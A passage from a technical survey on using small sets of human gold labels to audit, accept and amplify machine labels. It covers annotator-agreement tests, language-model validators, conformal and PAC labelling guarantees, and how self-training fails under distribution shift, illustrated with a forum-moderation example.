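Errors in the gold labels distort the measured accuracy too. Suppose the moderators and the labeller are each right on 95% of comments, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right (90.25% of comments) or both are wrong (0.25%), so the labeller's measured accuracy is 90.5%. A perfect labeller would score only 95%, while one that made exactly the same mistakes as the moderators would score 100%.

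Some tasks may have no correct label. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) studied messages to therapists that people had labelled with patterns of biased thinking, such as drawing sweeping conclusions from one bad experience. The original annotators had agreed on only 33.7% of the messages they both labelled. GPT-4's labels were much more consistent across five runs, with a kappa of 0.78.

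Sharma and colleagues asked three psychology experts which label they preferred for 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the human gold labels disagreed, without saying where each label came from. The experts split almost evenly between the two sources and disagreed with one another (kappa 0.20), and one of them rejected both labels in 45% of cases. Student models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than those trained on the human labels, but each was tested on labels from its own source. Consistent labels are easier to predict whether or not they are right, so the higher score is weak evidence that GPT-4's labels were better.

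### The alternative annotator test

When people disagree, even a good human annotator will not match the majority every time. A more useful standard is whether a model does as well as another annotator would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. On the forum, it would work like this:

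1. Set aside one moderator's labels.
2. For each comment, measure how well the model's label and that moderator's label each agree with the remaining moderators.
3. Find the share of comments on which the model does at least as well as the moderator, and the share on which the moderator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the moderator's share minus a margin ε, which allows for the lower cost of machine labels.
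5. Repeat this for every moderator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. This choice can decide the result. Suppose that, on 100 comments, the model agrees better with the others on 10, the moderator agrees better on 15, and they tie on 75. Counting ties for both, the model scores 85% and the moderator 90%. The model clearly wins with ε at 0.2, despite doing slightly worse than the moderator, but the evidence is too weak for it to win with ε at 0.1.

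The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items with three human labels each, replace one label per item with the model's, and measure how much the agreement within each group of three labels changes. By default, the model passes if they can be confident that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

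Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the datasets, and no model passed on the other four. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset also had independent correct labels, which let the researchers check the test itself. Eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

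The result means little when people barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also found that a model that follows the majority's view can pass while misrepresenting a minority's.

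Labels from a model that passes can still give inaccurate totals. The model may be about as good as one more moderator, but if it labels the whole pool, its particular biases affect the labels on all million comments. Correcting the totals is a separate step.

### Can models check models?

A second model used to check the first, in place of expensive human labels, can miss most of the errors. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as validators. The models judged whether pieces of automated feedback on high-school students' programs were valid, and human experts supplied the correct answers. Most validators accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a validator that accepted everything would have been more than 92% accurate.

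On the forum, a validator that accepted 96% of correct labels and rejected 25% of wrong ones would achieve little. At the 94.4% accuracy in the first example, the labeller would make 56,000 mistakes in a million comments. The validator would catch 14,000 of them and wrongly reject about 38,000 correct labels. The error rate among the labels it accepted would fall only from 5.6% to 4.4%.

Adding validators helped only partly, because they shared many mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did. All 14 validators missed the same 26% of the invalid labels (a figure caption in the paper gives 29%). Jain and colleagues caught 31% of the invalid feedback by rejecting feedback whenever at least four validators objected, compared with 19% by majority vote. They needed human labels to find that threshold.

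The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on pairs of sentences where one is supposed to be more acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of the 348 English pairs, so Tang and Qu could compare the models with panels of one, three and five people. When asked to choose the better sentence, the models agreed with the majority of the remaining judges on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose official label people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. These percentages are rough because there were only 19 such pairs. The gap was smaller on a larger French set with 112 such pairs, where the models caught 38–46% and one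 person caught 50%.

The validators' false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that other models find hard. Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings of individual sentences to flag doubtful pairs, then gave all the pairs to ten other language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those Gemini had flagged than on the rest. In Dutch, the gap was 13.4 points. Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore remove many valid, hard questions and make the benchmark too easy.

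Agreement between models can also be more reliable for some labels than for others. In Zhou and Li's study, two models were usually right when they agreed that a message needed only self-care, but only about a quarter of the time when they agreed that it needed urgent review by a clinician.

Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them. The moderators would also need to label a random sample of the comments the validator accepted, since those contain the mistakes it missed.

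## How do gold labels decide which machine labels to accept?

Most labellers are much more reliable on some comments than on others, so the moderators could keep the machine labels that are probably right and handle the rest themselves, rather than accept or reject the whole output. This usually means choosing a threshold for the labeller's confidence score. In self-training, developers tend to pick the threshold by experiment, as with FixMatch's 0.95. With held-out gold labels, the moderators can estimate how many mistakes lie above each possible threshold.

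### Threshold-based auto-labelling

Commercial services such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth use gold labels in this way, but publish little about how well it works. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analysed a method modelled on these services. On the forum, it would work like this:

1. The moderators label a random sample of the pool as a validation set, and a separate random batch for training.
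2. They train a classifier on the training batch.
3. They find the lowest confidence threshold above which the classifier's error on the validation set, plus a safety margin, stays under a target such as 5%.
4. The classifier labels every comment above the threshold. Those comments leave the pool, and the validation comments above the threshold leave the validation set, so that the two still match.
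5. The moderators label another training batch, chosen from the remaining comments that the classifier finds difficult, and return to step 2.

Unlike self-training, this method never trains the classifier on its own labels.

Even a poor classifier can label a lot of data accurately this way. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method on points from two concentric circles, one for each class, using classifiers that could only draw a straight line. No straight line separates the circles, so even the best such classifier gets half the points wrong. But a line can cut off a piece of the outer circle, where all the points belong to one class. The method labels that piece, removes it and draws a new line through what is left. It labelled nearly all the points with an error below 1%. Training a single classifier and keeping only its confident labels covered about 25%.

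The drawback is that this requires many validation labels. To keep the true error within a margin ε of the measured one, the validation set has to grow in proportion to 1/ε², as in any audit. Vishwakarma and colleagues also prove that if the set is too small, the true error will exceed the measured one by more than ε at least a quarter of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the error is below 1% takes about 300 validation items above the threshold, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on the validation set.

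The need for human labels was clearest on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, with a target error of 10%. Vishwakarma and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class, so 2,000 validation labels provided only about ten per class, and the method accepted no machine labels. With up to 20,000 human labels, 10,000 for validation and up to 10,000 for training, it labelled 32% of the pool, or at most about 32,000 photographs, with an error of 9.0%.

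Removing the safety margin raised the share labelled to 44%, but the error rose to 13.4%, well above the target. This is the winner's curse again, because the lowest threshold that appears to meet the target on the validation set often does so by chance. The margin can also be larger than necessary. On film reviews, with a 5% target and 1,000 validation labels, the method met the target without a margin and labelled 93% of the pool. Adding the margin reduced this to 70%.

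### Probably approximately correct labels

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) replaces the rough margin with a guarantee. The user chooses a maximum error for the finished dataset, such as 5%, and a probability of staying within it, such as 95%. The finished dataset uses machine labels where the labeller is most certain and expert labels for the rest.

Suppose the labeller gives each of the million comments a label and an uncertainty score U. For any uncertainty level u, let

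L(u) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[U_i ≤ u and machine label i is wrong],

where N is the size of the pool. This is the error that the finished dataset would have if the moderators accepted every machine label up to level u and labelled everything else correctly. They don't know L(u), but they can bound it:

1. They draw 500 comments at random from the million and label them.
2. For each level u, they count the sampled comments at or below u that have a wrong machine label, and use the count to calculate an upper bound on L(u) that holds with 95% probability.
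3. They find the lowest level at which the bound exceeds 5%.
4. They keep the machine labels below that level and label all the other comments themselves.

With 500 sampled comments, a standard upper bound on the error rate stays below 5% for up to 16 mistakes but exceeds 5% with 17. The moderators can sort the sample from highest to lowest model confidence and stop at the 17th mistake. If 80% of the pool has higher confidence than that comment, they accept those 800,000 machine labels and label the other 200,000 comments themselves.

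The moderators can try many levels on one sample without suffering the winner's curse, because L(u) can only increase with u. Each higher level includes all the mistakes of the levels below it. Let u* be the lowest level at which L(u) exceeds 5%. The moderators can miss their target only by accepting labels at u*, which happens only if their bound at u* is below 5% when the true value is above it. That single bound fails at most 5% of the time, so the whole procedure also fails at most 5% of the time, however many levels they try. The argument would not work for the error rate among accepted labels, which can go down as well as up when the threshold moves.

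Candès and colleagues tested the method with a 5% error target.

| Task | Error of machine labels alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 59.6% |

The number of expert labels saved depends on the accuracy of the machine labels and on how well the uncertainty scores separate right labels from wrong ones. The machine labels for misinformation were slightly more accurate than those for ImageNet, but saved less than a third as many expert labels. If wrong labels get the same uncertainty scores as right ones, no threshold can separate them. Candès and colleagues also tried improving the scores, and choosing between two models for each item, which saved about 42% of the expert labels in one experiment.

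A fixed threshold was unreliable. Accepting every label with an uncertainty below 0.1 gave an error of 10.1% on global warming and 7.1% on misinformation, both above the target. On other tasks, the same rule was too strict and sent experts items they didn't need to see.

These savings are small for label amplification. On ImageNet, each expert label produced about 2.5 labels in the finished dataset, and on political bias only 1.2. Dropbox's hundredfold multiplication had no such guarantee. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more accurate ones should save more, but people may still have to do most of the labeling when the task is difficult and the target is strict.

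It helps to have a cheaper alternative to a human expert. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to send easy items to a fast model, harder ones to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to people. On 500 mathematics problems, this cost 78.5% less than using experts alone, with an error below 5%. The test was fairly easy, since the same two models got only 6.6% and 5.2% of these problems wrong on their own in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *HyPAC*.

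### Accepting labels without finishing the dataset

The moderators are unlikely to label 200,000 comments. If they leave those comments out, more than 5% of the remaining labels could be wrong. The guarantee allows mistakes in 5% of the whole pool, or 50,000 comments, and all of them could be among the 800,000 accepted labels, an error rate of 6.25%. The possible error rate is much further above 5% when the method accepts few labels. On political bias, machine labels made up only 13.8% of the finished dataset, so up to 36% of them could have been wrong without breaking the 5% limit.

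Huang and colleagues control the error among the accepted labels instead. Their method, Conformal Labeling, compares each new label with the labeller's known mistakes on a calibration set, which is held-out gold used to set the acceptance rule. In the forum's audit, the labeller got 28 of 500 gold comments wrong. If a new label looks more certain than nearly all of those 28 mistakes, it is probably correct.

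The method expresses this as a p-value, the probability of seeing a label at least this certain if the label were wrong. With n₀ known mistakes and no tied scores,

p = (k + r) / (n₀ + 1),

where k is the number of known mistakes that look more certain than the new label, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. If two of the 28 mistakes look more certain, p is between 0.07 and 0.10.

A low p-value alone is not enough to accept a label, because among a million comments many wrong labels will have low p-values by chance. Huang and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, a standard way to limit the share of false discoveries when testing many hypotheses. They sort the m p-values in the pool from lowest to highest and find the largest j for which

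p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α · (j/m) · (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1),

where p₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest p-value, α the target error and n the size of the calibration set. They then accept the first j labels.

The forum's figures show where the formula comes from. From 28 mistakes in 500 comments, the method estimates that 29/501 of the pool's labels, about 57,900, are wrong. A wrong label has at most a 25% chance of getting a p-value of 0.25 or less, so accepting every label with a p-value in that range should let through about 14,500 mistakes. If 800,000 labels qualify, the estimated error rate among them is 1.8%, which meets a 2% target.

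Huang and colleagues added the factor (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) to the standard rule, which doesn't use the labeller's accuracy and allows for the possibility that every label is wrong. On the same 500 mathematics problems, with the model that got 6.6% wrong and a target of 5%, the standard rule accepted 0.1% of the correct labels and the corrected rule accepted 95%.

Huang and colleagues also informally compared their method, Conformal Labeling, with probably approximately correct labels. They used an image model that got 40% of ImageNet photographs wrong, and set a target error of 5%. The error among accepted labels was 5.0% for Conformal Labeling and 12.9% for the other method, but Conformal Labeling accepted only 26% of the correct labels, against 54%. The better choice depends on whether experts will label the remaining items. If they will, the error of the whole dataset matters; if nobody will,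 users need to know the error among the labels they have.

Conformal Labeling's guarantee is also weaker in that it holds only on average over many repetitions. In a test with multiple-choice questions, a 10% target and 1,000 calibration items, the error exceeded the target in 48% of runs, but it stayed below 11.4% in 90% of runs. With only ten calibration items, the error stayed below 21.4% in 90% of runs. Someone who will label one dataset once may prefer the other method, which guarantees meeting the target with 95% probability.

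The average can also hide differences between groups. On the same collection of questions, the method kept the overall error at 10% but exceeded it on questions about machine learning. Huang and colleagues address this by running the method separately within each group, which would mean separate gold sets for the forum's sports and politics boards. Easy items are also over-represented among the accepted labels compared with the pool. If abuse is harder to recognise than ordinary conversation, a dataset of accepted labels will contain too little of it.

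### Where the gold comes from

The two guarantees make different assumptions about the data. Candès and colleagues treat the pool as fixed. The comments, their correct labels and the labeller's mistakes can be anything, and the only randomness is in which comments the moderators draw. The guarantee comes from this random draw, so it still holds if the forum's language has changed completely since the spring. In that case, the labeller will make more mistakes, these will show up in the sample, and the moderators will have to label more comments.

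Conformal Labeling assumes that calibration and pool items are independent draws from the same distribution. HyPAC makes a similar assumption. Huang and colleagues note that users can satisfy it by drawing the calibration set at random from the pool, and then a shift from older data does no harm here either. The shift can do harm when users reuse an old gold set, which is tempting because it costs nothing.

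To see what happens then, Huang and colleagues calibrated their method on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to artificially brightened ones.

| Test photographs | Classifier's accuracy | Error among accepted labels, 5% target | Error among accepted labels, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.3% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Slightly brightened | 69.0% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Moderately brightened | 64.2% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
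| Heavily brightened | 52.8% | 5.6% | 11.8% |

The method narrowly missed both targets, even though the share of wrong labels in the pool had risen from 27% to 47%. The classifier probably became less confident on the brightened photographs, so most of its new mistakes fell below the threshold. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to moderate shift in practice, although their theory no longer applies.

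That conclusion rests on one kind of alteration, and some shifts in the data don't change the labeller's confidence. Suppose a new insult appears in 40,000 of the forum's comments, and the labeller confidently marks them all as acceptable. A calibration set from last spring contains no such mistakes, so the moderators would still accept 800,000 labels with an estimated error of 1.8%, but the true error would be closer to 7%. A fresh random sample of 500 comments would include about 20 with the new insult. Under the 5% rule for the whole pool, the 17th mistake would come early in the sorted list, so the moderators would accept far fewer labels.

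The sample also has to be drawn item by item from across the pool. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, studied how to label cells in microscope images of tissue, using labels derived from gene activity in place of a pathologist's. They divided a pancreas slide with 103,166 cells into 206 regions and calibrated standard methods on ten regions chosen at random, or about 5,000 cells. Over 200 repetitions, the final error rates spread widely around the 10% target. Cells in the same region resemble one another, so ten regions can easily be unrepresentative of the whole slide. For the same reason, the moderators would learn less from the comments in ten complete discussion threads than from the same number of comments drawn individually.

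### Pools that keep growing

A guarantee for a fixed pool does not cover comments that arrive later. The moderators could draw a new sample from each day's comments, but a separate gold set for every batch would soon become expensive. Zhang and colleagues, working with cell-type labels, spread the cost over a long series of batches. Experts check a random 10% of each batch, and the method uses the results to adjust its acceptance rule for the next one. For every cell, the method lists the cell types that remain plausible, and it accepts a machine label only if the list has no more than one entry. When the lists omit the correct type too often, the method counts more types as plausible, so the lists grow longer and fewer cells skip review.

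Because the checks are random, the long-run error stays within the target no matter how the cells change from batch to batch. With a 10% error target, about 70% of cells on a lung slide skipped review. On the pancreas slide, the method accepted almost no labels for endocrine cells, a rare type that the model recognised poorly. The guarantee sets no firm limit on error in the first few batches. The target also limits mistakes as a share of all cells, so the error rate among accepted labels can exceed it.

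Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, make fuller use of the experts' time by having them review every label below a confidence threshold and spot-check a small random share of those above it. A mistake found in a spot check raises the threshold a lot, because it stands for many others that nobody checked, while a mistake found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the moderators checked 5% of confident labels and wanted to miss at most 10% of the labeller's mistakes, a mistake found in a spot check would move the threshold 170 times as far as one found below it.

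This target is stricter than the others because it limits the share of the labeller's mistakes that escape review. If the labeller makes 56,000 mistakes in a million comments, missing 10% of them leaves 5,600, or about 0.6% of the dataset. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the comments or the confidence scores, but it is weak until the labeller has made many mistakes. In tests on political bias, global warming and two sets of photographs, the share of mistakes missed was generally close to the target. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the reviewer is always right, so if a moderator overlooks the new insult in a spot check, the threshold doesn't change.

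## Why does amplification fail when the unlabelled data differ from the gold set?

Audits and acceptance rules deal with mistakes a labeller has already made, but self-training can create new ones because the model learns from its own labels. When the unlabelled pool differs from the gold set, more of those labels are wrong, and the final model can be worse than one trained on the gold labels alone.

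### What unlabelled data can teach

A million unlabelled comments show which words tend to appear together, but not which comments break the forum's rules. A method can learn about the rules from these comments only by assuming that word patterns are linked to rule-breaking, for example that similar comments have the same label.

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied learning without any such assumption. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, which is more than any real pool could provide. For simple tasks where each input is a single number and the inputs are spread smoothly, they proved that this knowledge reduces the number of gold labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that the same holds for other tasks.

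The most common assumption is that each class forms a cluster, so the boundary between classes should run where the pool has few items. Ben-David and colleagues showed that this can mislead even when each class really is a single cluster. Suppose acceptable and abusive comments are equally common, and each comment has a hostility score. The scores are normally distributed within each class, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for acceptable comments, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for abusive ones. The best threshold is about 1.7, which mislabels 8.5% of comments. But the pool is thinnest at about 2.35, where a threshold mislabels 10.7%. (The paper gives 0.17 and 0.21, the sums of the two classes' error rates.) A larger pool would only locate the wrong threshold more precisely, but enough gold labels would lead to the right one.

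Generative models in the older sense have a similar weakness. Cozman and colleagues (2003) proved in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* that unlabelled data can increase a classifier's error even when more labelled data would reduce it. Suppose a model assumes that a forum has two kinds of comment, abusive and acceptable, each with its own vocabulary, but the biggest difference in vocabulary is between sport and politics. If the model is trained on only 500 gold comments, it has to fit its two kinds to the moderators' labels. When a million unlabelled comments are added, the two kinds that best describe the text are sport and politics, and the 500 labels are too few to change that.

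Unlabelled data can still be very useful. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) found large classes of problems where they bring a significant improvement, and FixMatch's results on photographs would be hard to explain if they didn't help. But the benefit depends on an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm, and an assumption that worked for the gold set may fail for a pool that differs from it.

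### A different mix of classes

Suppose the forum's classifier was well calibrated last spring, so that 95% of the comments it scored at 0.95 were abusive. The odds of abuse for such a comment were 19 to 1. After the label shift described earlier, in which abuse fell from 10% of comments to 2%, the odds are

19 × (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 3.5,

which is a probability of 78%. The classifier still gives the comment 0.95, so a threshold of 0.95 accepts labels that are wrong 22% of the time at the margin. The next classifier trains on those labels and learns to expect too much abuse.

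*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists distribution alignment among the usual ways to improve pseudo-labels. This method rescales the classifier's predictions so that the average share of each class matches a target. If the target is the gold set's mix of classes, alignment makes the forum's problem worse by pushing the classifier towards labelling 100,000 comments abusive when only 20,000 are. At least 80,000 of those labels would be wrong.

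The same method can undo the shift if its target is the pool's true mix, but nobody knows that mix exactly. Tian and colleagues point out that methods that adjust predictions to an estimated mix depend heavily on the estimate. If the moderators thought that 4% of the pool was abusive, the comment above would get a corrected probability of 88% instead of 78%.

### Classes that the gold set lacks

Now suppose swindlers start posting fake investment offers, which the moderators want to treat as a separate class. A classifier trained on "abusive" and "acceptable" can only choose between those two, and it may do so with great confidence. Most neural classifiers compute a raw score for each class, here a for "acceptable" and b for "abusive", and turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

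P(acceptable) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

An ordinary comment with raw scores of 9 and 5 gets a 98% probability of being acceptable. A scam that resembles neither class might have raw scores of 1 and −3, but it also gets 98%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Both comments pass a 0.95 threshold.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested how unfamiliar classes affect several methods, including pseudo-labelling. They trained a network to recognise six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10, with 400 labelled photographs of each. The unlabelled photographs came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of these were among the six animals. When the overlap was low, adding the unlabelled photographs could raise the error above that of training on the 2,400 gold labels alone.

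The same methods had helped when the pool contained the same classes as the gold set. With 4,000 labels spread over all ten classes, pseudo-labelling reduced the error from 20.3% to 17.8%, and the best method reduced it to 13.1%. Oliver and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned on matching data, and note that retuning might have narrowed the gap on mismatched data. *RealMix* (2019), which responded to their study, reported an improvement over gold labels alone even with a very different pool.

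Researchers now call this problem semi-supervised learning in open environments. *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies unlabelled pools that can differ from the labelled data in their classes, features or distribution. An overview, *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024), describes cases where inconsistent unlabelled data make a model perform worse than one trained on the labelled data alone. *C-Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a method withstands a contaminated pool, because accuracy on a clean pool is a poor indicator of this.

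The obvious remedy is to reject unfamiliar items before they get a pseudo-label. This requires a measure of unfamiliarity other than the classifier's confidence, such as the distance to the nearest gold comment. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses distances to find images that have changed in style or quality. The method uses features from a pretrained network to measure how far each image is from a set known to be familiar. It labels the nearest few as familiar and the furthest few as changed. It then repeatedly adds images that are closer to one group than to the other, and stops when the variety within the changed group levels off. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues report that it works nearly as well as detectors trained on labelled examples of both groups.

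Some changes are too subtle for any detector. If familiar and changed items are equally common, even the best possible detector is wrong on a share

½(1 − d)

of them, where d is the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With d = 0.2, the best detector gets 40% wrong. A scam full of financial jargon would be easy to spot on a football forum, but a new insult made from ordinary words might not be.

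Rejection also removes comments that the moderators wanted to label. If the forum opens to Portuguese speakers, a good detector will reject nearly all the Portuguese comments. That prevents wrong labels, but the moderators still need gold labels for some Portuguese comments.

### Clues that work only in the gold set

A classifier can also make mistakes on familiar words, because a word that predicts a label in the gold set may not predict it in the unlabelled data. Suppose much of last spring's abuse came from arguments about one match against a team called Rovers, so the word "Rovers" predicts abuse in the gold set. By the autumn, people mention Rovers in all kinds of comments, and the word no longer predicts abuse.

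One might expect self-training to entrench this mistake, but Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that it can remove it. They studied classifiers that add up evidence into a score s, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Self-training then reduces the average of

e^(−|s|)

over the pool, which rewards the classifier for scores far from zero.

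Suppose the real evidence in a clearly abusive comment gives a score of 3. Mentioning Rovers adds 1 and not mentioning it subtracts 1. If half of such comments mention it, the average loss is ½(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.077. If the classifier gave the word no weight, the loss would be e⁻³, or 0.050, so training on clear comments reduces the weight on "Rovers".

Doubtful comments have the opposite effect. If the real evidence gives a score of 0, the loss is 0.37 when the classifier uses the word "Rovers" and 1 when it doesn't. Self-training favours scores further from 0, and only "Rovers" can move the score for these comments, so the classifier learns to rely on it more. Whether the misleading clue fades or grows therefore depends on how many comments the classifier can already judge on real evidence.

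The theorem requires a first classifier that is fairly accurate on the pool and doesn't rely too heavily on the misleading clue. It also requires well-separated classes and a continuous range of cases from clear to doubtful. Without that range, the clear cases may already have such extreme scores that they barely affect the loss, so an isolated group of doubtful cases determines what the classifier learns.

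Chen and colleagues tested self-training on handwritten digits that they had coloured. In one gold set, colour matched the digit 95% of the time, but in the unlabelled pool colour was unrelated to the digit. The first classifier, trained on the gold set, got 82% of the pool's digits right, and self-training raised this to 91%. When colour matched the digit 97% of the time in the gold set, the first classifier got only 72% right, and self-training lowered this to 67%.

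Amplification could easily be failing for the moderators without their knowing it, because their held-out gold data come from last spring and contain the same arguments about Rovers as the rest of the gold set.

### Confident errors on new material

The gold set may also contain no examples of some kinds of data in the pool. A classifier trained only on English comments still gives every Portuguese comment a score, perhaps based on capital letters, exclamation marks or the few words the languages share. It may be confidently wrong, because its training never penalised errors on Portuguese comments.

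The largest test of self-training on this kind of change is *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). It added 14.5 million unlabelled items to eight datasets with real distribution shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or photographs from new wildlife cameras. It compared models trained on gold labels alone with models that also used the unlabelled items. Each task in the table has its own measure, and higher scores are better.

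| Task | Gold labels alone | Pseudo-labels | Noisy Student | True labels for the extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 82.0 | 67.7 | 86.7 | – |
| Land use, later satellite images | 34.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| Animals, new cameras | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
| Activity of new types of molecule | 28.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | 69.4 |
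| Product reviews, new reviewers | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | 56.4 |

Simple pseudo-labelling helped on only one of these tasks, and by far less than the variation between training runs. The most worrying result is on the tumour task, where pseudo-labelling lowered accuracy at the new hospital by 14 points, even though the unlabelled images came from that hospital. Accuracy there varied by about eight points between runs, which is too little to explain the drop. The gold labels came from three other hospitals, and on new images from those hospitals accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.3%. An audit with held-out gold labels from the original hospitals would therefore have made pseudo-labelling look like the better method.

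Noisy Student did better on tumours and land use. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it did so because it trains the teacher fully before using its labels, whereas simple pseudo-labelling and FixMatch start with labels from a half-trained network. FixMatch scored 71.0 on the tumour task, also well below the model trained on gold alone. A method that used the unlabelled images only for pretraining, without predicting labels for them, had the best score on that task, 91.4. But on the wildlife cameras, the same method did worse than training on gold labels alone.

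The forum most resembles the toxic comments task, where the score is the model's accuracy on the demographic group it classifies least accurately. Even true labels for the extra comments raised this score by only 2.8 points, so pseudo-labels had little room to improve it. For the wildlife cameras, true labels raised the score by 11.8 points, so the images contained useful information that self-training failed to extract.

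Difficult inputs still reduce the quality of pseudo-labels, even though newer pretrained models cover far more languages and image styles than these older ones. In *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling*, Cho, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained FixMatch on photographs in 100 classes, with labels for 10% of them. It labelled 74.1% of the photographs correctly when all were clean, but only 65.4% when 30% of the collection was corrupted. If the clean photographs were as easy to label as before, only about 45% of the corrupted ones got the right label. The gold labels came from the same partly corrupted collection, so the network had seen corrupted examples with correct labels. A gold set made before the corruption appeared would probably have led to worse results.

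### Errors that build on each other

All these errors can grow when self-training runs for several rounds, because a model tends to become more certain of its own mistakes when it trains on them. This is called confirmation bias. The classifier that mistook affectionate uses of "clown" for abuse might score 3,000 of them at 0.96 in one round and 0.99 in the next, without any new evidence.

Semantic drift is a gradual change in what the class contains. Many of the 3,000 comments are about goalkeepers, so in the next round the classifier treats "goalkeeper" as a sign of abuse. Comments about goalkeepers often mention penalties, so it then treats "penalty" as a sign too. After a few rounds, the classifier may flag ordinary match reports, even though each step looked reasonable given the labels from the previous step.

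A small gold set makes this failure more likely. In image segmentation, *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that threshold-based methods accepted pseudo-labels more freely as the labelled set shrank, and many more of the accepted labels were wrong.

Including the gold set in each round of training, as FixMatch does by putting gold images in every batch, helps limit the damage. Chen and colleagues did the same when they trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour matched gender perfectly in the gold set but not in the pool. Self-training with the gold labels included raised accuracy on the pool from 81% to 88%.

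But the gold set anchors the classifier only on the kinds of comments it contains. If none of the 500 training comments contains "clown", the classifier can mislabel every such comment in the pool and still get every gold comment right. To prevent this, the moderators would have to add some of these comments to the gold set between rounds.

### Adapting in small steps

When the pool has changed gradually, a classifier can sometimes adapt to the change. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) analysed a method called gradual self-training. On the forum, a classifier trained on the moderators' labels from March would label April's comments, and a new classifier would train on those labels. The new classifier would then label May's comments, and so on until the autumn.

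The first test of the method used rotated handwritten digits. The gold digits were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the target digits by 55 to 60 degrees, and unlabelled digits covered the angles in between. A second test used American high-school portraits, with gold labels for 1905–1935 and a target period of 1969–1973. The table shows the accuracy on the target data.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
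|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the target data only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The order accounted for most of the difference, since the third method used the same intermediate digits as the fourth. A classifier for upright digits mislabels most digits that are steeply rotated, so training on those labels improves it little. But it labels most slightly rotated digits correctly, and a classifier trained on those labels can handle a slightly larger angle.

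For linear classifiers, Kumar, Ma and Liang proved a limit on how much one step can increase the loss, a measure that counts items on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it:

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − ρ/γ)] · old loss + α + sampling error.

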